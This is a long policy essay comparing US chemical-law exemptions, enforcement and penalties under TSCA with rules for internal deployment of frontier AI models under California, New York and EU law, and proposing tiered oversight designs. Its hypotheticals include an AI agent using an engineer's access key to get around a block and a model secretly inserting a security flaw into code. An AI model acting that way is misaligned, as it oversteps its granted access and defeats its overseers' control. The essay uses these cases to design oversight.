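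Another exception covers finished articles. EPA counts an object as an article if it has a particular shape or design for a particular use, keeps that design in the finished product, and undergoes at most incidental chemical changes in use. A car painted with the additive and a plastic sheet containing a research stabiliser both qualify, but a can of paint containing the additive does not. A metal ingot does not qualify either, because its shape only makes it easier to ship.

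Both exceptions apply only if the company made the product in the course of legitimate research. EPA also expects the company to consider whether the articles are risky. The company must record that some of the additive went into cars, but it doesn't have to record who got the cars.

The company may also burn leftovers as fuel, or react them to form other substances and sell those. EPA first proposed to allow only the extraction of useful components, then added reactions after companies asked about other ways of recycling. The exception covers only the leftovers, so a new substance made from them would presumably need its own notice. These provisions were all still in EPA's regulations in July 2024.

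These cases share a rough logic, although EPA doesn't put it this way. In each, fairly little of the unreviewed substance reaches anyone in a form they could use for something else. Burning or reacting the additive destroys it, paint on a car mostly stays on the car, and an impurity is usually a small part of the product.

### A reviewed chemical with a new use

A chemical that has passed review can still become more dangerous if somebody uses it differently. EPA can therefore issue a significant new use rule, which names particular uses of a chemical and requires anyone planning one of them to notify the agency at least 90 days beforehand. EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* lists what the agency considers when it chooses the uses:

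- how much of the chemical companies are likely to make and process
- whether the use changes how people or the environment come into contact with it
- whether the use makes that contact greater or longer
- how companies will make, distribute and dispose of it

These rules often follow an EPA order on a new chemical. Suppose EPA allows the additive on condition that nobody sprays it. The order binds only the company that filed the notice, so another company could later make the additive and spray it. EPA generally closes this gap by making spraying a significant new use for everyone. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025) did this for a group of chemicals already under orders. EPA can also write such a rule for a use nobody has proposed, if it thinks the planned use is safe but another might not be.

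Research on the new use is exempt. Under EPA's *Conditions for research and development exemption* (2023), a company can experiment with spraying small quantities without notifying EPA, if it meets much the same duties of review, warning and supervision as for a new substance. But the rule on leftovers is looser than for a new substance. The company may use them commercially in any way that EPA has not named as a significant new use, presumably because EPA has already reviewed the chemical once.

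A significant new use rule works badly when the regulator has only just learned of an old use. Inhance Technologies treats plastic containers with fluorine, a process that unintentionally creates some PFAS. In 2020 EPA completed a rule on certain long-chain PFAS that, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?*, made almost any use of them a significant new use. EPA later found that PFAS from the containers could have entered their contents. Inhance filed the required notices under protest but kept treating containers, and in December 2023 EPA ordered it to stop making the PFAS.

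A federal appeals court threw out the orders in March 2024. According to Justia's *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024), the court ruled that a process that had been running for decades could not be a "significant new use", and that EPA would have to use a different part of TSCA that requires it to weigh costs against benefits. Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* reports that the court also rejected EPA's argument that any use it had not known about was new.

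The problem in the TSCA ruling could easily arise under an AI law. If the law required notice of "new" uses of internal models, a developer could say that its engineers were already using a model that way before the law took effect, and the regulator would have no record to check. Requiring developers to list their existing uses on the day the law takes effect would prevent most of these disputes.

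### Products made with an unreleased model

The unreleased model in the earlier example writes code for a product on sale and helps build its own successor. AI-written code is common at AI companies. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, although some of it may have come from models that customers could also use. Would the chemical exceptions, if applied to AI, cover all the resulting products?

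Taken literally, the exceptions would have nothing to apply to, because a program written by a model contains none of the model's weights and the customer never receives the "substance." The comparison is useful only if the law covers the model's influence on the product, which would extend the chemical rule in a way EPA has never attempted.

On that view, the impurity exception fits poorly, because an impurity is there by accident, while the code is what the customer is paying for. The article exception fits better. A program built for one job is a little like the painted car, and a library of code that other programmers build into their own products is more like the can of paint. But a finished program can do damage in ways that the paint on a car can't, because it can receive updates and send instructions to other machines.

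The condition about legitimate research would matter more than the type of product. The exceptions would let a company ship code from a genuine trial of the model, but not code from everyday use. Somebody would have to check the company's claim to be doing research, because otherwise it could ship almost anything by calling everything research.

A developer might instead have its internal model write millions of worked solutions, train a smaller model on them and sell the smaller model. This resembles reacting leftover material into another substance, which a chemical company may do freely, though a new substance would then face its own review. The smaller AI model might not face one, because it could fall outside the Californian law if its own training took less than 10^26 operations, even though it learned from a model well above that threshold.

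The released model may also have inherited behaviors from the internal one, and a tester who doesn't know where the training data came from has less idea what to look for. A rule could require notice only when the internal model supplied some minimum share of the data, but shares shrink quickly. If each model supplies 20% of the training data for the next, the first model's share, counted along the chain, is 20% in the second model, 4% in the third and 0.8% in the fourth. A flaw might not shrink at the same rate, because each model could pass it on in full. Copying TSCA's "any amount" rule instead would require a notice for practically everything the company sells.

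Keeping records seems more practical than requiring a notice for every product. To follow the internal model's influence, a developer would need to record:

- which version of the model produced the code or data, and when
- what access the model had at the time, and which safeguards were off
- who checked the output, and how
- which products and later models used it

The last item goes beyond the chemical rule, which stops at the article and doesn't require tracking where the cars went. This item matters if the developer later discovers that the model had been inserting a security flaw, because the company then has to find every product that contains the model's code. Much of this would be easy for code, since programmers already use systems that log each change to a program. It would be harder for training data, which developers filter and mix from many sources.

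The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to such a record. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires a report on each covered model that a developer places on the market. The report must describe how the developer built the model, including its training method and data, and how anyone has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline the developer's plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An internal model could therefore appear in the report on a product it helped to build, though perhaps only in a sentence. The chapter requires no such report for ordinary software that the internal model writes.

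California's transparency report requires much less information about a model's origins. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of risk assessments. Developers don't have to report which other models wrote the code or the training data. New York copied the requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

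### Reviews of a system that keeps changing

EPA can review the paint additive once and rely on the result for years because its molecular identity is fixed, but an AI model can keep its name while almost everything else about it changes.

Kwon and Casper call this problem static compliance, the second of their three gaps. Laws tend to be written as if a company finishes a version, assesses it and leaves it unchanged until the next one. That is roughly true of products, because customers complain when an update breaks something they depend on. An internal model has no such customers. Its developer can train it further on the company's own code every night, connect it to other models, or copy it into a dozen variants that each develop differently.

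In Kwon and Casper's hypothetical example, a developer assesses a system in January and then changes it daily through February, with more training, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system may be able to do much more than the assessment described, but the company has disclosed nothing because it judged each change too small to matter. Kwon and Casper don't claim to know how often this happens.

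### Who decides that a model has changed

The EU Code has the most detailed triggers for updating a report. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case that the risks are acceptable "has been materially undermined". The examples Samwald and colleagues give include a material change in what the model can do or tends to do because of further training, additional tools or more inference compute (the computation a model uses while it works). They also include a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents, near misses and new evidence that the original tests were unreliable.

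The developer must say in the original report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case. This is useful because it makes the company name some of its own triggers before it has a reason to avoid them. If the developer deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

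Kwon and Casper object that the developer decides what is material, so a series of small changes might never trigger an update. The wording gives the developer somewhat less discretion than that suggests, because the test is whether the case in the last report still holds, and several small changes can together undermine that case even if none does so alone. But the developer applies the test itself, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if it gets the answer wrong.

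The Code also requires lighter tests, often automated, throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses and justifies its own triggers for these tests. Kwon and Casper describe the triggers as specific thresholds in computation or access, but the Code gives those only as examples. If the AI Act covers the model, these tests can begin before release, but a model that doesn't count as placed on the market has no report to update.

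California requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Those disclosures are the public transparency reports due on release, so even a substantial change doesn't require one if the model stays inside the company. A California Assembly analysis shows that this was at least partly deliberate, because amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal models with confidential summaries to the state.

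The main safeguard for internal models is therefore the regular schedule of summaries. The usual interval is three months, but the law lets the developer replace it with "another reasonable schedule" that it communicates to the state. The review that accompanies a decision to use a model extensively might happen only once, even if the model keeps changing for a year.

New York's law has the same provision on substantial modification, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It also creates an office with rulemaking power, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might be able to define substantial modification itself instead of leaving that to each company.

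### Ten small changes

Imagine an internal model that completes 30% of a set of difficult research tasks when its developer assesses it at the start of January. The developer then makes one change a week for ten weeks. Each change raises the success rate by 8% of its previous level, and the developer's policy treats anything below 10% as immaterial:

30% × 1.08^10 ≈ 64.8%

The model now completes more than twice as many of the tasks, and the developer has followed its policy every week. Suppose also that the week 4 change gave the model internet access and the week 8 change let it start training runs. Different rules would require a new assessment at very different times.

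| Rule | When it requires a new assessment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any single change of 10% or more | Never | Everything in this example |
| A fixed date every three months | Week 13 | Whatever happens between the dates |
| A total rise of 25% since the last assessment | Weeks 3, 6 and 9 | Changes that the chosen test doesn't measure |
| Named events, such as internet access or starting training runs | Weeks 4 and 8 | Gradual improvement without new access |

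The single-change rule can fail even when the developer is honest. Suppose the developer tests its system on a fresh set of 200 tasks each week. The first change raises the true success rate by 2.4 percentage points, but chance alone could easily move the score by four or five points from one week to the next, so the developer might sincerely report no clear difference. By week 10 the total rise is almost 35 points, far too much to put down to chance. A real change is much easier to see if each version is compared with the last one assessed instead of with the previous week's.

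With fixed dates, an outsider can tell whether a report is late without knowing anything about the model. Fixed dates also catch changes nobody thought to define. But in this example the model could be starting training runs for about five weeks before the next date, and a shorter interval would mean more assessments of models that had barely changed.

A cumulative threshold is based on how much the model has improved, so a developer whose model barely changes has little to do. EPA orders use a similar threshold when they require a company to test a new chemical once production reaches a certain volume. Production volume is easy to add up, but an AI developer has to choose a test to measure progress, and Kwon and Casper warn that companies may train models to do well on the tests that count. The 25% threshold is also hard to measure at first, because it corresponds to a rise of 7.5 points,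 which is barely distinguishable from luck on a test with only 200 tasks.

Named events are closest to significant new use rules. A regulator would decide in advance that certain kinds of access need a fresh assessment, regardless of how capable the model is or how small the developer thinks the change is. An inspector could check for most of these events in access records. The exemption for research on a new use would carry over quite well, since the developer could first try the new tool in a sealed environment and use the results in its assessment. The weakness is that someone has to anticipate each event.

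These approaches would work better together than separately. A developer could run cheap automated tests after every change, carry out a full assessment when the total rise or a named event required one, and report on fixed dates. The EU Code already contains parts of this arrangement, and it lets a developer reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, which should keep routine updates from becoming a burden. However, it lacks a threshold set by someone other than the developer.

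Any cumulative rule would also have to cover copies. If a developer copied the model in week 2 and treated the copy as a new system, the count would restart from a higher level, and the developer could repeat this indefinitely. To prevent this, changes to each variant would have to be counted from the last version that was assessed. Conditions on the original, such as a ban on internet access, would also have to apply to its copies, much as EPA extends an order on one manufacturer to all others that make the same chemical.

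## Misuse, inspection and penalties

Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for the TSCA research exemption. EPA can check only after the work has begun, and it may never check. How well the exemption works therefore depends on how likely EPA is to discover a false claim and how large a fine it can impose.

### How a false claim comes to light

Suppose the company with the paint additive runs its pilot plant on ten days in a year and makes 15 kg each day. It sells all 150 kg to a furniture maker as an ordinary product but records the work as research in its files.

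An inspection is the most direct way for EPA to discover misuse. *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (Sullivan, 2025), EPA's guidance for its enforcement staff, states that section 11 of TSCA lets the agency inspect companies and issue subpoenas. An inspector could ask for the records that the exemption requires, see that one furniture maker received the whole 150 kg, and question whether the company used the chemical for research.

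Under section 11 of TSCA, inspectors can't examine financial data, prices, most sales data, or research data that TSCA doesn't require, unless EPA described them in the written notice of the inspection. The test plan and invoices would be the best evidence of whether the work was research, but EPA has to know to ask for them in advance.

Large document requests can turn up information that regulators didn't know to ask for. During the PFOA case, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of papers, in which the agency found three more studies that it thought the company should have reported. But EPA was already pursuing DuPont by then, so the studies added to an existing case.

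Importers have to certify at the border that their chemical shipments comply with TSCA, and inspectors can compare those certifications with the TSCA Inventory. A pilot plant that makes its own additive creates no such record. Even with imports, a lot can go unreported. In mid-2026 EPA announced a case against a chemical supplier that it accused of failing to disclose imports of hundreds of millions of pounds of toxic chemicals.

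Someone who knows about the misuse may also tell EPA. The U.S. Code (2023) includes sections on protecting employees and on citizens' lawsuits against violators. A chemist at the company is more likely to report the misuse than the furniture maker, which may not know that EPA never reviewed the additive and has no reason to complain if the paint looks good.

The company may also report itself. EPA has tried to encourage this by reducing penalties for companies that do, so whether it works depends on what the penalties are.

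### How EPA calculates a penalty

The January 2025 policy gives a single table of penalty amounts for EPA's main chemical programmes, but when issued, its detailed instructions covered only existing chemicals that EPA has restricted. For new chemicals, EPA told staff to keep using Neylan's 1989 *Amendment to the TSCA Section 5 Enforcement Response Policy*. Anyone calculating a penalty for violating the research exemption must therefore take the type of violation from the 1989 policy and the dollar amounts from the 2025 one.

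The new policy may not last. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases New TSCA and FIFRA Enforcement Policies* notes that EPA released it days before President Biden's term ended and calls its relevance unclear. The policy is also only guidance, and EPA can depart from it.

EPA first places the violation on a scale from level 1, where harm was most likely, to level 6. It then classes the amount of the chemical as minor, significant or major. The level and class together determine a penalty, which EPA usually multiplies by the number of days the violation happened. Finally, it adjusts the total for things like past violations and cooperation.

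Under the 1989 policy, a company commits a level 2 violation if it fails to label a research substance properly and another company processes it. The violation becomes level 1 if the substance reaches consumers or escapes into the environment. Any other breach of the research exemption counts as a failure to file a premanufacture notice, as if the company had never had the exemption.

The policy isn't quite consistent about this, because elsewhere it lists poor supervision and poor record-keeping under the exemption as separate kinds of violation. Read literally, though, the policy means that a company that lost its records could face as heavy a penalty as one that never did any research.

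The January 2025 amounts give the following penalties for the paint additive before any adjustment. This is an illustration, and EPA might classify a real case differently.

| What the company did | Level and class | Amount per day | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent 5 kg to another company for processing without a research label | Level 2, minor | $5,821 | 1 | $5,821 |
| Sold 150 kg of an additive that EPA would have cleared | Level 3, minor | $2,911 | 10 | $29,110 |
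| Sold 150 kg of an additive that EPA would have restricted | Level 1, minor | $9,702 | 10 | $97,020 |

EPA's penalty for each day a label is missing is twice its penalty for each day of producing, without notice, an additive that it would have cleared. EPA treats a label as a way of controlling danger because it warns people who are about to handle the substance, whereas a missing notice mainly deprives the agency of information.

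The daily count produces an odder result. If the company had made all 150 kg in one day, the amount would still fall in the minor class, which goes up to about 340 kg for a missing notice. The second row would then come to $2,911 instead of $29,110, even though the same furniture maker received the same additive.

### Missing records and living organisms

Under the policy, if a company has no production records, EPA assumes that the violation belongs in the major class until the company supplies data showing otherwise. Ten days at level 3 would then cost $291,070, ten times the figure in the table. A company with honest records of small batches could therefore reduce its penalty substantially by showing them.

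EPA also puts violations involving genetically engineered microorganisms in the major class, regardless of the amount, because even a tiny amount may reproduce. It would move a violation down a class only if it identified the microorganism as low-risk. If a company sells one batch of an illegally made substance, the policy treats all the other batches as commercial too.

These rules would carry over to AI fairly well. If a developer had kept no logs for an internal model, a law could presume that the model had been in heavy use with broad access. Developers would then have a reason to keep logs, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove how many copies had been running. The rule about batches would be as harsh for a model with mixed uses as TSCA's "any amount" rule.

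### Fault, profit and size

TSCA imposes strict liability, so EPA doesn't have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the law. Sullivan's policy raises the penalty by up to 25% if the violation was deliberate, and by up to 100% if the company has repeatedly broken similar rules. Knowing or wilful violations can also lead to prosecution.

The policy is meant to keep companies from profiting by breaking the law. EPA can add to a penalty the costs a company avoided and the profits it made from an unfair advantage over competitors that complied. But the total can't exceed the legal maximum for each violation, which was $49,772 in January 2025. If a company made $5 million from one day's illegal production, EPA could recover only a small fraction of that through the penalty for that day.

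EPA may reduce a penalty that a company can't afford, but it doesn't raise one because a company is rich. A large chemical company and a firm with 40 employees would both start from a penalty of $2,911 for the same 15 kg.

### The discount for owning up

Under the 1989 policy, EPA reduces a company's penalty by 25% if the company discloses a violation before EPA learns of it, and by another 25% if it does so within 30 days of having reason to believe it may have broken the rules. EPA can take off up to 15% more if the company takes the steps EPA expects, and another 15% for a good attitude. Each percentage applies to the original penalty, so the four reductions can total at most 80%.

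In one of the policy's examples, a company makes an unlisted chemical on 50 days a year for five years. It reports itself promptly, and EPA's review finds nothing wrong with the chemical:

250 days × $6,000 = $1,500,000

$1,500,000 − 80% = $300,000

If an inspector had found the violation first, the company might have had to pay the full $1.5 million. Let *q* be the chance that EPA finds out on its own. A company that cares only about this penalty will expect to pay less by staying quiet if:

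*q* × $1,500,000 < $300,000, so *q* < 20%

This leaves out the chance of prosecution, the bad publicity and the further penalties that build up if production continues. A sensible company might therefore disclose even when *q* is well below 20%. But an 80% discount can be worth very little to a company that thinks an inspection is unlikely.

In another of Neylan's examples, a company waits 75 days to report a violation, does so only after hearing about a pending inspection, and then misses two deadlines for handing over its records. EPA gives it no discount and adds 15% for its attitude, raising the penalty from $2 million to $2.3 million.

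Companies also benefit from a time limit on penalties. In *3M v. Browner* (1994), a case about chemicals imported without notice, a federal appeals court held that EPA must start penalty proceedings within five years of a violation, regardless of when it discovers the violation. In two of the policy's examples, written before that ruling, EPA penalises companies for eight years of illegal production. Under the ruling, it normally couldn't penalise them for the oldest three years. A company that briefly misused the research exemption and then stopped could therefore eventually be safe from a penalty.

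### Chevron, Cytonix and Wilbur-Ellis

The clearest case on the research exemption is EPA's September 2018 settlement with Chevron. EPA accused the company of failing to label chemicals properly when it sent them to other companies for research, and counted three violations, one for each of three days. National Law Review's *EPA Issues Penalty Associated with Violation of R&D Exemption* (2018), an article by lawyers at Bergeson & Campbell, called the penalty minor compared with what TSCA allows. The lawyers thought the case was news because, in their experience, the exemption seldom attracts enforcement.

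At the January 2025 amounts, three days of level 2 labelling violations would cost between $17,463 and $116,430 before adjustments, depending on the quantity of chemicals involved. Even the higher figure is trivial for a company the size of Chevron. The more useful effect may have been on other companies, since the lawyers advised anyone relying on the exemption to review their files.

The other two cases concern companies that made new chemicals without filing a notice. Neither outcome depended on the research exemption, but the cases give some idea of how long EPA enforcement takes and how large the penalties are.

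| Company | What EPA alleged | Settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron | Research chemicals sent to other companies without proper labels, on three days | September 2018 | Minor by TSCA standards |
| Cytonix | A new fluorinated chemical made without a notice or a low-volume application | May 2025 | $190,525 |
| Wilbur-Ellis | A new chemical made at least 29 times without notice, and other reporting failures | June 2026 | $630,737 |

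Cytonix had developed its chemical to replace one containing longer fluorinated chains. *EAB Issues Consent Agreement and Final Order for TSCA Section 5 Violations* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) reports that inspectors noticed a possible problem in 2022, EPA identified the likely violations in 2024, and the settlement followed in May 2025. The company said it had mistakenly believed the chemical was on the Inventory. Once it learned otherwise, it stopped production and locked away its stock. It neither admitted nor denied EPA's specific allegations.

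About three years passed between the inspection and the penalty, even though the company apparently cooperated and the basic question was whether a substance was on a list. EPA would presumably move faster in an emergency, since TSCA lets it ask a court to seize a chemical that presents an imminent hazard.

Wilbur-Ellis, an agricultural company, made its new chemical at several sites in California and one in Washington state. EPA (2026) announced the settlement on 4 June. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026) report in *EPA Announces Settlement with International Agribusiness Company for TSCA Violations* that the company had also processed a chemical listed as inactive on the Inventory and had failed to submit production data on three others. If the whole penalty had been for the 29 occasions, it would have come to about $21,750 each, but the real figure must be lower because part of the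 penalty was for the other violations.

Wilbur-Ellis had made an unreviewed chemical at four sites. To return to compliance, it filed the missing premanufacture notice, which was the main remedy, and corrected its production data. Bergeson and colleagues called the case fairly routine.

### What a short list of cases can mean

One case on the research exemption is hard to interpret because nobody counts how often companies use it, so there is no total to compare the case with. The number of cases depends on three things, two of which are unknown even roughly:

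cases = uses of the exemption × share that break the rules × share of those that EPA catches

Suppose companies used the exemption 10,000 times. If 1% of those uses broke the rules and EPA caught 1% of the violations, there would be one enforcement case. There would also be one case if half the uses broke the rules and EPA caught one violation in 5,000. The enforcement record would be the same in both situations, even though compliance would be high in the first and poor in the second.

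Other evidence also suggests that few violations are detected. Lawyers who work on these rules say that EPA seldom checks. EPA learned about the bacteria on Advanced Genetic Sciences' roof only after it had approved the company's field test, and companies in the 1991 audit programme turned out to have thousands of overdue reports on chemical risks. But we can't infer from a low detection rate how many companies cheat. A careful laboratory would meet many of the conditions anyway, such as labelling bottles, and a company that really is doing research has little to gain from breaking them.

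The usual way to settle such a question is to inspect a random sample. If EPA visited 200 randomly chosen users of the exemption and found serious violations at ten, it could estimate that about 5% of users had them. But EPA would need a list of users to sample from, and a self-executing exemption doesn't produce one. The low-volume exemption does, because every holder must send EPA a notice.

This problem would be smaller for AI. There are so few frontier developers that an inspector with the legal power could visit them all every year. Deciding which of the thousands of jobs running on a developer's computers to inspect would be harder, but a random sample would be practical if the developer kept complete logs.

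### Drugs sold as research chemicals

Online drug sellers use the research label more crudely. They sell vials of semaglutide and similar weight-loss drugs marked "for research use only" or "not for human consumption". Substances sold legitimately to laboratories for experiments don't need the approval that a medicine does, but many of these sellers' customers plan to inject them.

In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to several of these sellers, including Summit Research Peptides. Under American law, whether something is a drug depends largely on its intended use, and the FDA can look beyond the label for evidence of that use. The sellers' websites described what the products did in the human body, so the FDA concluded that, despite the labels on the vials, the sellers were selling unapproved drugs for people.

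When the FDA sends a warning letter, it tells the company to explain how it will fix the problem but does not impose a fine. If the response is poor, the FDA can seize products or seek a court order. The owner of a small website can close it and reopen under another name, so the letters probably stop fewer sales than they seem to.

The FDA's approach resembles TSCA's, since both depend on what a substance is really for. But the drug sellers had to advertise to the public to find customers, and their advertisements revealed what the drugs were for. A developer that called its everyday coding model a research project wouldn't have to advertise. The evidence of the model's real use would be in access logs, engineers' messages and the code itself, all inside the company.

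### Fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Large developers can face these penalties for failing to publish or send a required document, making prohibited false statements, failing to report an incident or not following their own safety frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

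Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore increases with company size once turnover exceeds €500 million.

For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest fines compare as follows. The TSCA figure is only for scale, since TSCA doesn't apply to AI models.

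| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Share of annual revenue | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA | $49,772 for each day | 0.0002% | 78 seconds |
| SB 53, California | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, New York | $3 million, after a first violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The state fines are too small to deter such a company by themselves. If skipping a review let it use a better model for research a week sooner, that week would almost certainly be worth more than $1 million. Publicity, angry customers and worried investors may deter it more, but only if someone finds out.

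TSCA's maximum looks even smaller, but it can grow because each day is a separate violation. If a developer used an unreleased model for 150 days without giving the state a summary that was due, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 million if that counted as one violation and $150 million if it counted as 150. The developer would have a good argument for the lower figure, because SB 53 doesn't say that each day counts separately.

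A very small unit can instead make penalties excessive. EPA normally counts each illegal sale of a restricted chemical as a violation. To avoid absurd totals when a company sells thousands of identical products online, Sullivan's policy lets staff count only 45 of every 100 violations. In the policy's example, 42,000 sales count as 18,900 violations. The maximum penalty falls from $2.1 billion but is still about $941 million. A law that counted every task an internal AI model performed would produce absurd totals within hours, so it would probably be better to count violations by day or by model.

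The AI laws also differ in what a regulator can check. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. But a developer could resist these powers for a purely internal model by arguing that the Act doesn't cover it. SB 53 clearly covers some internal use, but it sets up no inspection programme. California's Attorney General would have to rely on general powers to investigate, and would first need a reason to be suspicious.

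Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The Commission's power to fine these companies began only on 2 August 2026, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November shows that a state is willing to take a frontier developer to court, though no court has ruled on the case.

If an AI developer's duties start only at release, even a large fine would leave a gap that TSCA doesn't have. EPA can charge a company that misuses the research exemption with failing to file a premanufacture notice. The AI developer would have no equivalent notice to file, so if it misdescribed its internal use as research, it might be liable only for a false statement.

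### The June 2026 export controls

The US government's fastest action against a frontier developer in 2026 relied on export controls, which were written for another purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis of the episode also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

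The action shows how much stronger an order to stop can be than a fine. If the imaginary $20 billion developer earned half its revenue from two models, 19 days without them would cost it about $520 million, roughly 520 times the largest single fine under SB 53. The loss would also be immediate, whereas Cytonix paid its penalty about three years after the inspection.

Improvising with export law was fast, but it left the rules unclear. TSCA sets out what EPA must conclude before it restricts a new substance, so a chemical company can prepare its notice accordingly. An AI developer has much less idea which capability will trigger an order under export law, what evidence would lift it or how long it will last, so even a cooperative developer will find it hard to comply in advance.

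A law written for another purpose may also fail in court. A court struck down EPA's orders against Inhance, the company whose containers had leached PFAS, because the judges thought the agency had used the wrong part of TSCA, even though TSCA was the right statute. The government might win a similar argument about export controls, especially where national security is involved, but the dispute would be about what counts as an export, and the model's safety would remain unresolved in the meantime.

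Export controls are a particularly poor fit for internal deployment. They mainly cover technology that leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and a model used only by American staff in the United States does neither. The rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, so they might reach a developer with an international workforce. But the government's power over a dangerous internal model would then depend on the nationality of the engineers using it.

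## What an exemption for internal AI use should require

The chemical schemes suggest three ways to design an exemption for internal AI use, though the AI versions are extrapolations that no legislature has proposed in this form. This section compares them using a hypothetical developer.

The developer has 2,000 staff and has just trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold. It has no plan to release the model, but wants to give staff access and run 6,000 automated agents, which are copies of the model that work through tasks with little supervision. 3,000 agents would write code for the company's products, 2,500 would run experiments for the model's successor and 500 would do safety research.

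### Three designs

The self-executing design follows the TSCA research exemption, the notified design follows PPORD, and the reviewed design follows EPA's rules for testing engineered microorganisms outdoors. The AI versions need stricter record-keeping and much earlier expiry dates than the chemical originals.

| | Self-executing | Notified | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer starts research with the model | Staff or agents are about to use the model | Staff or agents are about to use the model |
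| Filing | None | A short notice covering the model, its test results, its users and what it can reach | An application with a risk assessment and plans for monitoring and shutdown |
| Wait | None | 14 days, unless the regulator objects | At least 60 days, until the regulator approves in writing |
| Limits on use | Research only | Uses in the notice, subject to any conditions the regulator adds | Uses named in the approval |
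| Containment | A qualified employee chooses it | The developer describes it and the regulator can tighten it | Inspectors test it before the regulator approves it |
| Records | Research plan, access list and activity logs, which stay with the developer | The same, plus quarterly totals for the regulator | The same, plus logs that the regulator can read at any time |
| Inspection | On request | On request and at random | Before approval and during use |
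| Expiry | When the research ends | After six months, unless the developer justifies an extension | After six months, or when the model changes significantly |

Under all three, the developer would still have to report evidence of serious danger, as chemical companies must during exempt research.

Training ends on day 1. On day 25 the developer wants to let its agents start training runs without asking anyone. On day 140 an agent uses an engineer's access key to get around a block. The logs record this, but nobody outside the company suffers any harm. The regulator would know the following:

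| | Self-executing | Notified | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Nothing | That the model exists, what the tests found, who will use it and what it can reach | The same, plus how the developer plans to contain, monitor and stop it |
| Day 30 | Nothing | That agents can now start training runs | Whether inspectors have found a way around the controls |
| Day 365 | Nothing, unless an inspector has visited or the developer has reported a danger | How much the developer has used the model and how its access has changed | All of this, the incident with the key, and much of what the model did for its successor |

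A strict official would argue that the 3,000 agents writing product code are not doing research. Under the self-executing design, the developer would decide whether they are, and no official would know there was anything to dispute.

The notified column assumes that the developer must report new kinds of access, whereas PPORD leaves such updates to the company. Even with that requirement, the regulator would probably learn about the key only if it asked for the right logs.

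### What the designs would cost

If compliance took five people under the self-executing design, ten under the notified one and 40 under the reviewed one, at $500,000 per person per year, the annual costs would be $2.5 million, $5 million and $20 million. These numbers are guesses, but even the largest is modest for a frontier AI developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

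The wait would probably cost more than the staff, although less than its length suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Say that research runs at 1.6 times its unaided speed with the old model and 1.9 times with the new one. The higher figure matches METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the lower one is invented. The progress lost in a 60-day wait, measured in days of work at the new speed, would be:

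60 × (1 − 1.6 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 9.5 days

A 14-day wait would delay research by about two days. But if the new model doubled the speed of research, the 60-day wait would delay it by 30 days. The wait therefore delays research most when the new model is a big improvement, which is also when a regulator has most reason to want the wait.

### Sorting the work into tiers

A tiered rule could assign different kinds of work to different designs, since no single design would suit them all. Under the self-executing design, the regulator would not know about a model that is helping to build its successor. The reviewed design would make a safety researcher wait two months to run a harmless experiment.

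The developer would file one notice for each model above the threshold, not for each experiment. It should file when training begins, because Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that any dangerous properties will probably arise during training. These notices would also fix a weakness of the TSCA exemption, which leaves EPA with no list of users to inspect.

Low-risk experiments would then be exempt automatically, without the developer having to apply. The model would have to run in a sealed environment with no internet connection, no access to production code and a limited computing budget. Nothing it produced could be used in a product or to train another frontier model. The 500 safety agents could start on day 1 if their work met these conditions.

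Ordinary work would need the notice and the 14-day wait, so the 3,000 product agents, more than half of the total, could start on day 15. Building a successor would need a review, so the 2,500 agents assigned to that work would have to use the old model until at least day 61.

An inspector can't easily check what an engineer intends, so access should determine what falls in the successor tier. An account would need approval if it could change the company's training code, supply training data for a frontier model or start a training run above a set size. Open internet access could require approval too, for the same reasons EPA treated outdoor tests differently from laboratory work.

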